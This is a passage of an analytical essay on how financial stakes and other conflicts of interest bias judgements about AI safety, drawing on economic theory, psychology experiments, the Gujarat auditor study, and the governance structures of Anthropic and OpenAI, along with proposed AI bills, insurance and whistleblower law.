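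If ten conflicted judges all called a system safe, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that it was dangerous would fall from 20% to below 1%. Agreement among ten executives of the same company is weaker evidence, because they all own its shares, have seen the same tests and talk to one another.

Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement with a first adds evidence for a claim only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted followers agree with him either way, so their agreement adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. In the example, if the other nine executives just repeat the first one's opinion, the chance of danger stays at 15%.

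The experts need not work in isolation. If the second listens to the first one's reasons, looks for flaws the first missed, and agrees only after finding none, his agreement counts because he could have disagreed.

The same test applies to people who are worried. In a 2017 interview quoted by Alexander, Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, who had also written a paper with him. Christiano later left to found a nonprofit and spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Because the two men had worked closely, their shared worry is weaker evidence than the same worry in two strangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, while Geoffrey Hinton has given a range of 10% to 50%. These estimates differ, so they are evidently not all repeating one number, though they could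 still rely on some of the same arguments.

Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was more serious than one person's financial interest, partly because a layperson would find it harder to see. The colleagues who would normally expose a mistake may be making the same one.

### Why talk loses detail

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two groups. In the first, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify what they say. The second began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the speaker knows more than the listener and may send an imprecise message.

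Suppose danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants the level of precautions to match the danger, while an executive who knows the danger wants precautions 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, an executive who saw a danger of 60 would report 50. If the regulator learned to add 10, the executive would report 40 instead, so no exact figure can stay believable.

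The executive can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator then sets precautions at the middle of the range he reports, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". An executive who sees a danger of exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from both 35 and 85. He prefers 35 if he sees less than 70 and 85 if he sees more, so he has no reason to lie.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in communication of this sort, the speaker always in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds. The table applies the theorem to the example and gives the most detailed report that can remain believable.

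| How much lower the executive wants precautions | Ranges he can report |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0–36, 36–64, 64–84, 84–96, 96–100 |
| 10 points | 0–70, 70–100 |
| 25 points or more | none |

The reports are least precise when the danger is low. "Below 70" covers both a nearly harmless system and a fairly dangerous one, so the regulator sets precautions at 35 even if the danger is only 5. A company with a safe product is therefore hurt by its own conflict of interest and would benefit from a way to prove what it knows.

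The theory describes a speaker who knows the truth and deliberately distorts it. A sincere executive who always underestimated danger by 10 points would be easier to correct, because he would not lower his estimate further to offset the regulator's correction. In practice, though, nobody knows how many points to add. And if wishful thinking leads him to the same low estimate whatever the danger is, the regulator cannot work out the danger by adjusting that estimate.

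### When rivals bring out the truth

Courts hear both sides in the hope that each will reveal what the other hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works, assuming that the parties can prove what they say.

A well-informed and suspicious listener may be able to learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose a company has a safety grade from A to D, which it can publish or withhold but cannot fake. A company with an A will publish it. Listeners then know that any company withholding its grade has a B or worse, so a company with a B will publish too, and then so will a company with a C. Listeners can then conclude that any company still withholding its grade has a D.

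This reasoning works only if listeners know that the grade exists and that the company wants to look safe. It also fails if companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic gave such a reason for its redactions to METR's assessment, so a reader who assumed that every redacted passage contained bad news might have been wrong.

Competition can help listeners who are less suspicious or know less, provided the parties' interests are opposed enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. In practice, that party must also be able to prove it. A rival will gladly prove that OpenAI's latest model has a security flaw. Rivals have less reason to publicise a danger common to every company's models, because doing so might hurt them all. Safety groups would publicise it, but they may not have the evidence.

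Vaccari (2023) points out that many facts are only partly verifiable and that people can often misreport them without too much expense or trouble. Hearing from several parties may still help. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite theoretical work by Battaglini in which consulting more than one party was useful even though nobody could verify what they said. But when Jensen Huang calls worries about AI "made up" and Amodei calls them urgent, neither can prove what will happen, and hearing opinions from two people with different interests doesn't guarantee that listeners will learn the truth.

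Telling listeners about a speaker's motives can backfire. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studied a seller who reveals information to steer buyers towards the products that earn him most. If the law made him disclose how profitable each product was, he could no longer steer buyers this way, and he might reveal less about the products themselves. Some buyers would then be worse off even though they understood his motives better. The result concerns sales rather than safety, but it is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest is enough.

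### A biased insider or a neutral outsider

The disinterested judge in the first example was also well informed, and few people in AI are both. A regulator more often has to compare a biased insider with a neutral outsider who has seen much less.

Suppose the insider is the conflicted judge who loses by warning, and the outsider recognises 60% of unsafe systems but also calls 30% of safe ones unsafe. Suppose also that the two advisers' mistakes are unrelated, and that the regulator, who must release or block each of the 1,000 systems, makes the best use of whatever advice he has. Blocking a safe system causes a loss of 1 unit. The table shows the total loss for different losses from releasing an unsafe one.

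| Cost of releasing one unsafe system | No advice | Insider only | Outsider only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 148 | 200 | 148 |
| 3 | 600 | 428 | 480 | 414 |
| 6 | 800 | 800 | 720 | 582 |

When an unsafe release causes a loss of 1 or 3 units, the regulator would release everything if he had no advice. The insider's advice is then worth more than the outsider's, because the regulator mainly needs believable warnings and the insider rarely gives false ones.

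At 6 units, the regulator would block everything unless the chance of danger were below about 14%. The insider's reassurance leaves it at 15%, so he would still block everything, while the outsider's lowers it to 12.5%, which is just low enough for him to go ahead. A biased insider is therefore most useful to someone who would go ahead unless warned, and least useful to someone who must first be convinced that it is safe.

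Even at 6 units, the regulator gains a lot by consulting the insider as well. If both advisers say "safe", the chance of danger falls to about 9%, and if the insider warns of danger, the regulator can act on it. Ignoring him because of his shares would raise the total cost from 582 to 720.

These results depend on how much more the insider knows than outsiders do. Inside knowledge seems to have mattered more than bias in estimating the speed of Anthropic's research, since the company's private estimate was closer to METR's than outsiders' guesses were.

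Suppose the risk is catastrophic, and releasing an unsafe system would do 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The regulator should then allow a release only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 0.1%. Even after the well-informed, disinterested judge says it is safe, that chance is still 5%. No single person's assurance would be enough, so the regulator would need test results or other evidence he could examine.

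Someone who values an insider's knowledge can let him make the decision or ask him only for advice. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compared these options in a model where the expert chooses what to find out. If he has the final say, he learns what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, the listener discounts advice based on that kind of research. Deimen and Szalay found that in some situations the expert responds by gathering information that is equally useful to both of them, and that asking for advice then works better than handing over the decision.

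### Judging one's own bias

A shareholder cannot tell whether his shares have affected his opinion just by examining his thoughts. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) reviewed research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias mainly in others. Pronin, Lin and Ross tested for it directly in 2002, and Ballantyne treats it as widespread.

One cause is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward, where they usually find no sign of bias. They may remember trying hard to be fair and assume they succeeded. An executive who lost sleep over a product release could easily take that as proof that he judged it objectively. Even when Pronin and Kugler showed observers reports of what other people had been thinking, the observers believed the reports but still rated those people as more biased than themselves.

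People also tend to assume they see the world as it is, so that an informed person who disagrees must be biased. In an experiment by Reeder and colleagues, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a stronger influence on him than supporters did. People's tendency to rate themselves above average also contributes.

Ballantyne compares a person who may be biased to the pilot of a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning while leaving her sure that it is sound. If she calculates that she has enough fuel, redoing the sum won't help, because she would be checking it with the same impaired brain, so she needs an oxygen detector. In an early experiment on low pressure, onlookers let air back into a sealed chamber when they saw that the two scientists inside had turned blue and could hardly stand, but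 the scientists' notes include an indignant complaint about whoever had turned the tap.

An executive who rechecks his own arguments is in much the same position. Ballantyne doubts that people can usually correct themselves, because they would have to know what was influencing them, by how much and in which direction, and want to fix it. Psychologists often recommend arguing against one's first opinion, but people who try this sometimes become more convinced that they were right.

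Training may help more than Ballantyne expected. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that a college course greatly reduced some errors in decision-making and that the improvement lasted at least 16 months. The course taught students to follow accepted rules of reasoning. The study did not test whether someone with a fortune in shares could learn to keep those shares from influencing their judgement.

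### What critics must check

Ballantyne mainly criticises people who dismiss their opponents as biased. He gives the example of someone at a school music contest who thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat disagrees, and turns out to be Aksel's father. His opinion deserves less weight, but that might change if he were a professional judge trained not to favour his own students.

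A critic of an AI executive should therefore ask whether owning shares tends to bias judgements of this kind, and whether the executive owns enough for it to matter. Experiments with assigned roles support the general claim, and company filings can show how much the executive owns. The critic should also look for anything that might offset the bias, such as a long record of similar warnings from before the executive had a stake. People often don't look for such evidence, and Kruger and Gilovich found that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than those others really are. The critic should consider his own interests too. If his career depends on AI being dangerous, others have the same grounds to discount his opinion.

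Disagreement alone rarely shows that an opponent is biased. Ballantyne makes an exception for cases such as the Flat Earth Society, where the evidence is so strong that bias may be the best explanation for rejecting it. Yampolskiy compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, but he acknowledges that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker, so he prefers to call doubts about it scepticism rather than denial. If he is right about the evidence, doubting the danger of superintelligence does not by itself show bias, and the case for discounting sceptics in the industry has to rest on what they stand to gain.

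### Lower confidence, stepping aside or neither

Ballantyne concludes that people should hold many of their controversial opinions with less confidence. For a stakeholder estimating a danger, this means moving towards the estimate he would expect from an equally well-informed person with no stake, rather than towards 50%.

The earlier illustration, in which opposing interests split an estimate of 5% into about 3% and 8%, gives a rough idea of how large the bias might be. If an executive's own estimate is 3% and he thinks he may have been biased to that extent, he could raise it to 5%. He should say that he has done so, or a listener might repeat the correction and arrive at about 8%. An executive who could gain from either alarm or calm does not know which way to correct, so he would do better to give a wider range.

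Ballantyne also mentions recusal, in which deans and journal editors step aside from decisions that might involve bias. Recusal suits decisions better than beliefs, because a director can leave a vote to colleagues but still has to form his own opinion. A director who steps aside from a vote can still give evidence. If everyone with a job or shares at OpenAI had stepped aside in November 2023, the three independent directors would have made the decision about Sam Altman, but they would still have needed the memo from Ilya Sutskever and the screenshots from Mira Murati.

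Recusal helps most when the remaining people know enough to decide. If they don't, it can replace a biased decision with an uninformed one. It also achieves little if the person who steps aside still chooses what evidence the others see.

Sometimes a stakeholder does not have to do either. If he concludes that his own company's model is too dangerous to sell, and has nothing to gain from saying so, his shares are no reason to doubt that conclusion, though he could still be wrong for other reasons. He can also rely less on his own judgement if he and a critic agree which results would count as failure before anyone runs a test. The test would then serve the same purpose as the pilot's oxygen detector, as long as he accepts the result.

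## Arrangements that make safety judgements less dependent on stakeholders

A director can step aside from a vote if he suspects that his shares have biased him. Other arrangements can work even if he never notices the bias. A company can stop paying its safety staff in shares, or give the final decision to people who own none. A government can control who chooses outside evaluators, make companies buy insurance and protect employees who report a danger.

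### Paying safety staff in cash

Nearly all staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release. Adam Scholl (2024) objected in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that the people responsible for warning of danger could lose huge sums by doing so, and proposed paying them in cash instead.

If an evaluator owns $2 million in shares and her warning delays a release and lowers the share price by 10%, the warning costs her $200,000. If the company had paid her the same amount in cash, the warning would cost her nothing directly. A large company can easily afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Giving 200 evaluators an extra $500,000 a year in cash would cost $100 million, less than 0.1% of the $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its IPO and a private share sale alongside it, according to Zinner (2026),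 in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A commenter on Scholl's post added that, because the change is so simple, a company's refusal to make it would be informative.

Accounting researchers have studied chief executives rather than evaluators, and their findings are mixed. Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007) found that companies were much more likely to misstate their accounts when the chief executive held very valuable stock options. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) compared executives at more closely matched companies and found no such pattern.

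Some Anthropic employees have argued publicly for keeping their shares. They can give the proceeds to charity, and Anthropic matches such gifts. One employee described a three-to-one match for early staff on up to half of their shares, so someone with $10 million in shares who gave away $5 million could direct $20 million to charity. An employee with shares may also be more persuasive inside the company, because he can tell colleagues that the caution he recommends will cost him money too. If safety staff gave up their shares without getting cash in return, some researchers might choose better-paid work on making models more powerful. Scholl's proposal avoids this problem if total pay stays the same.

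Paying safety evaluators in cash instead of shares would probably remove only some of their bias. One shareholding employee said he never noticed his shares affecting his decisions, but research on the bias blind spot makes that weak evidence. His better argument was that friends, colleagues and a stable, prestigious job distorted his judgement far more than money did. Forensic experts and debaters also shifted towards their assigned side without owning any part of it. An evaluator paid in cash still wants to keep her job and her friends, and may believe that the world is safer if her company wins. A company could protect her job by requiring a board committee to approve her dismissal, but it can't do much about the friendships.

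Promising shares to charity changes the stake without removing it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If a co-founder's $20 billion holding lost 10% of its value, the co-founder would lose $400 million and the charities would lose $1.6 billion. A co-founder who cares deeply about those charities might mind their loss more. Giving shares away doesn't necessarily reduce a founder's control either. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

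### Directors chosen by people without shares

A company can also leave its staff's shares as they are and give the final say to people who own none. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but this doesn't make its directors answerable to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges. The company therefore set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees gained the right to elect more directors over time. They now elect four of the seven directors, and a share held by the co-founders' company carries enough votes to elect the other three.

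The trustees' power is mostly indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the registration statement gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust can also block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

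In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have no money at stake, but they are likely to depend on Anthropic's staff for technical evidence, and most of those staff own shares.

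The Trust can even lose its majority on the board if one of its seats is left empty. In early October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. In a tie, the chief executive has the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

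The trustees also have ties to the company that don't involve shares. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic and serve renewable one-year terms. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait several years before taking such a job would weaken this incentive.

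Mowshowitz also concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees other than the co-founders receive special shares that carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits, though many also own ordinary shares. If Mowshowitz is right, people with large financial stakes in Anthropic can remove a check that the company designed to be disinterested.

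OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that has controlled the company since the restructuring of October 2025. It appoints and can remove all of the company's directors. Unlike the Trust, it has a large financial stake, valued at about $130 billion in OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation, as set up in October 2025 |
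|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | four of seven | all |
| Its financial stake | none | about 26% of the company |
| Who runs it | trustees who are not on the company's board | nearly the same people as the company's board |
| Power over releases | through its directors, with other powers undisclosed | its safety committee can halt them |

The Foundation's directors could do more good with its money if OpenAI's shares rose, so they have the same kind of motive as Anthropic's founders after their pledges. Most of them also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained some safeguards before she agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee,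 sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

These rules tell directors what to consider, but a director who sincerely underestimates a danger can obey them and still approve the release.

### Whether formal power would hold

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but it reinstated him after the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's directors could face the same threat if employees chose to leave with a popular founder.

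Investors and suppliers can apply pressure without votes. Zinner found that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the directors stopped selling a dangerous model, Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe its suppliers.

However, the $117 billion from the share sales would cover a year's commitments and leave about $46 billion, so a board that wanted to halt a release would have some time. Going public would also let employees sell their shares on the stock exchange, so no single investor could make the sale depend on a leader's return, as Thrive Capital reportedly did in 2023. But if the board's decision lowered the share price, employees would see every day how much money they were losing.

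Legal protection shields directors from only some pressures. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation could have considered other interests, and its directors would have been protected from a lawsuit, but its engineers could still have resigned.

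The directors might do better to prepare the staff before a crisis. The employee with $2 million in shares in the earlier example based his choice on whether he expected his colleagues to stay. If Anthropic published the agreement that governs the Trust, along with the grounds on which its directors might remove a leader, employees would be less likely to see a removal as a coup. A named successor would also give them a reason to stay. Neither measure guarantees that the staff would accept the decision, and no AI company has tested either in a serious dispute.

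Directors may have some influence without firing anyone, because a chief executive who thinks they might fire him has a reason to answer their questions. That influence weakens if he believes an attempt to fire him would fail.

### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosing a stake is easier than removing it, but it leaves listeners to correct for the stake themselves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how well disclosure works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others studied the jars closely and advised the guessers. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate, as did some of the advisers. The other advisers earned more when the guesses were high, and only some of the guessers they advised were told this.

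| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed suggested values $4 higher than those whose conflict stayed secret. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.70 more, so their guesses still went up. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off.

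Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. An adviser who expects his advice to be discounted may exaggerate to make up for it, as the executive did in the earlier example of a regulator who adds 10 points. He may also feel freer to exaggerate because he has given fair warning. The participants were mostly students dealing with strangers, so advisers had no reputation to protect, whereas a chief executive caught exaggerating could lose much more.

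Later experiments found that the effect of disclosure depends on the circumstances. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, more of them avoided it if they knew they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

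Disclosure should therefore help most with people who can still refuse a stake, such as a safety researcher choosing between cash and shares, or an evaluator considering a job offer from a company she tests. It will help less with Anthropic's co-founders, who disclosed their holdings in the registration statement and kept them. A regulator hearing a company's case would do well to learn about its employees' shares from a public register, and to decide after those employees have left the room.

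### Changing who pays the judge

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that independence can improve judgements and change what companies do. The state required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a state pollution regulator that changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

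Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

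The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear because the regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations and could close a plant. More accurate readings might have achieved little if the regulator had not been willing to act on them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment can't be separated from the effects of the central fund and the repeat measurements. The result is still more useful for AI than most laboratory findings, because the auditors were professionals with real clients and the researchers measured changes in pollution itself.

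An AI version might charge every large developer a fee, pay evaluators from the common fund and let a public body assign evaluators to developers. A second group could then repeat a sample of the tests. If an evaluator falsified five results and each test had a 20% chance of being repeated, the second group would repeat at least one of the five about 67% of the time.

Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only the most obvious pressure on an evaluator's judgement. A company that can decline to invite the evaluator back still has some of the power that a Gujarat factory had over its auditor.

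AI also differs from air pollution in ways that would weaken the reform. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while only a few organisations have the skill to examine a frontier model. If three evaluators took turns at five companies, they would soon know the staff well and might hope to work there. Technicians can measure smoke from the same chimney twice, but repeat tests of AI suit only narrow questions, such as whether a company left out a test that the model failed.

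### Evaluators in the pending bills

Members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

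The bills differ in how much they would reduce a company's control over the evidence. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see evidence the company had not published. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

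Government evaluators also face pressures. An administration that wants its country's AI industry to beat foreign rivals may not welcome an alarming report, and an official may hope to work for an AI company later. These interests are at least different from a shareholder's, and the public can vote the government out.

Anthropic had circulated a draft bill of its own, which *Politico* published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. That could make it easier for new evaluators to start work, which matters when there are so few. It could also let a company pick an evaluator who is incompetent or eager to please, unless someone else made the choice, as in Gujarat.

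Under the same draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but such a risk is hard to prove when nobody can measure the danger well. In the earlier example, where a release could do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, a regulator should block the release if the chance of danger is above 0.1%. A court that demanded proof that disaster was more likely than not would allow releases with a risk of up to 50%, which is 500 times that threshold.

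The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei sided with the states in his second essay. The leaked wording may never have reflected his view, or the criticism may have changed his mind.

### Making danger cost money sooner

Evaluators supply better evidence about danger, and liability changes what a company loses if it ignores that evidence. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though the largest disasters would cost more than a company could pay.

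Gabriel Weil (2024) suggested a way round this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court could award punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. Suppose such near misses are 100 times as common as the $1 trillion disaster they resemble. If each one cost the company $10 billion in extra damages, its expected bill would be the same as if it could be made to pay for the disaster itself.

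The company would then have a reason to care about catastrophe while it could still pay. But a judge or jury would need to estimate how much more common near misses are than catastrophes, and companies and critics would dispute that estimate for the same reasons they now dispute the danger. US courts also limit how far punitive damages can exceed the harm actually done.

Insurance can make a company pay every year for the risk of a distant disaster. If an insurer covers a company for $20 billion and thinks there is a 3% chance each year of having to pay it all, it must charge at least $600 million a year. If better safety measures cut the chance to 1%, they would save the company $400 million a year. An executive who plans to sell his shares next year would notice that saving, though he might ignore a disaster ten years away.

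The insurer also makes an independent judgement of the danger and loses money if that judgement is too optimistic. It can inspect the company, insist on precautions or refuse to cover it. But insurance can increase the danger, because a company that no longer bears the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their efforts outweigh this effect. He collected examples of insurers that enforced safety rules and paid for safety research, and of others that underpriced their policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

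Trout concluded that ordinary competition would probably not produce good insurance against AI catastrophes. He proposed a law requiring a few major developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. A company could not meet the requirement through its own insurer that covered only itself. With a single insurer, no competitor could attract customers by underestimating the danger. Each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to want them to be careful.

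But if the developers owned the insurer, the people judging the danger would again work for stakeholders. The owners would all want low premiums, and an insurer that underestimated a rare disaster might collect premiums for years before anyone found out. A $20 billion policy would also cover only 2% of a $1 trillion disaster, so the premium would reflect little of the harm to outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which could gain from such a law. He discloses this in the paper and says his employer did not fund the research.

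### Protecting people who report danger

An evaluator or insurer who visits for a few weeks may never hear what employees discuss every day. OpenAI's exit agreements showed how easily a company could discourage former staff from speaking. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

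The main protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on more general laws. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect a wider range of AI workers and prevent companies from making them waive that protection by contract.

Laws against retaliation have a mixed record. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees brought only 17% of the cases to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

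In health care, where the government is often the customer, employees who report fraud can receive a share of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but a gap that large suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

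A reward could offset what an AI company employee would lose on his shares by reporting a danger, but it would also give him a reason to exaggerate. Paying only after a regulator has confirmed the report would reduce this problem. Fraud usually leaves money that can be recovered and shared with the person who reported it, whereas a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. A reward scheme for AI would therefore need its own source of money and a definition of the dangers worth reporting.
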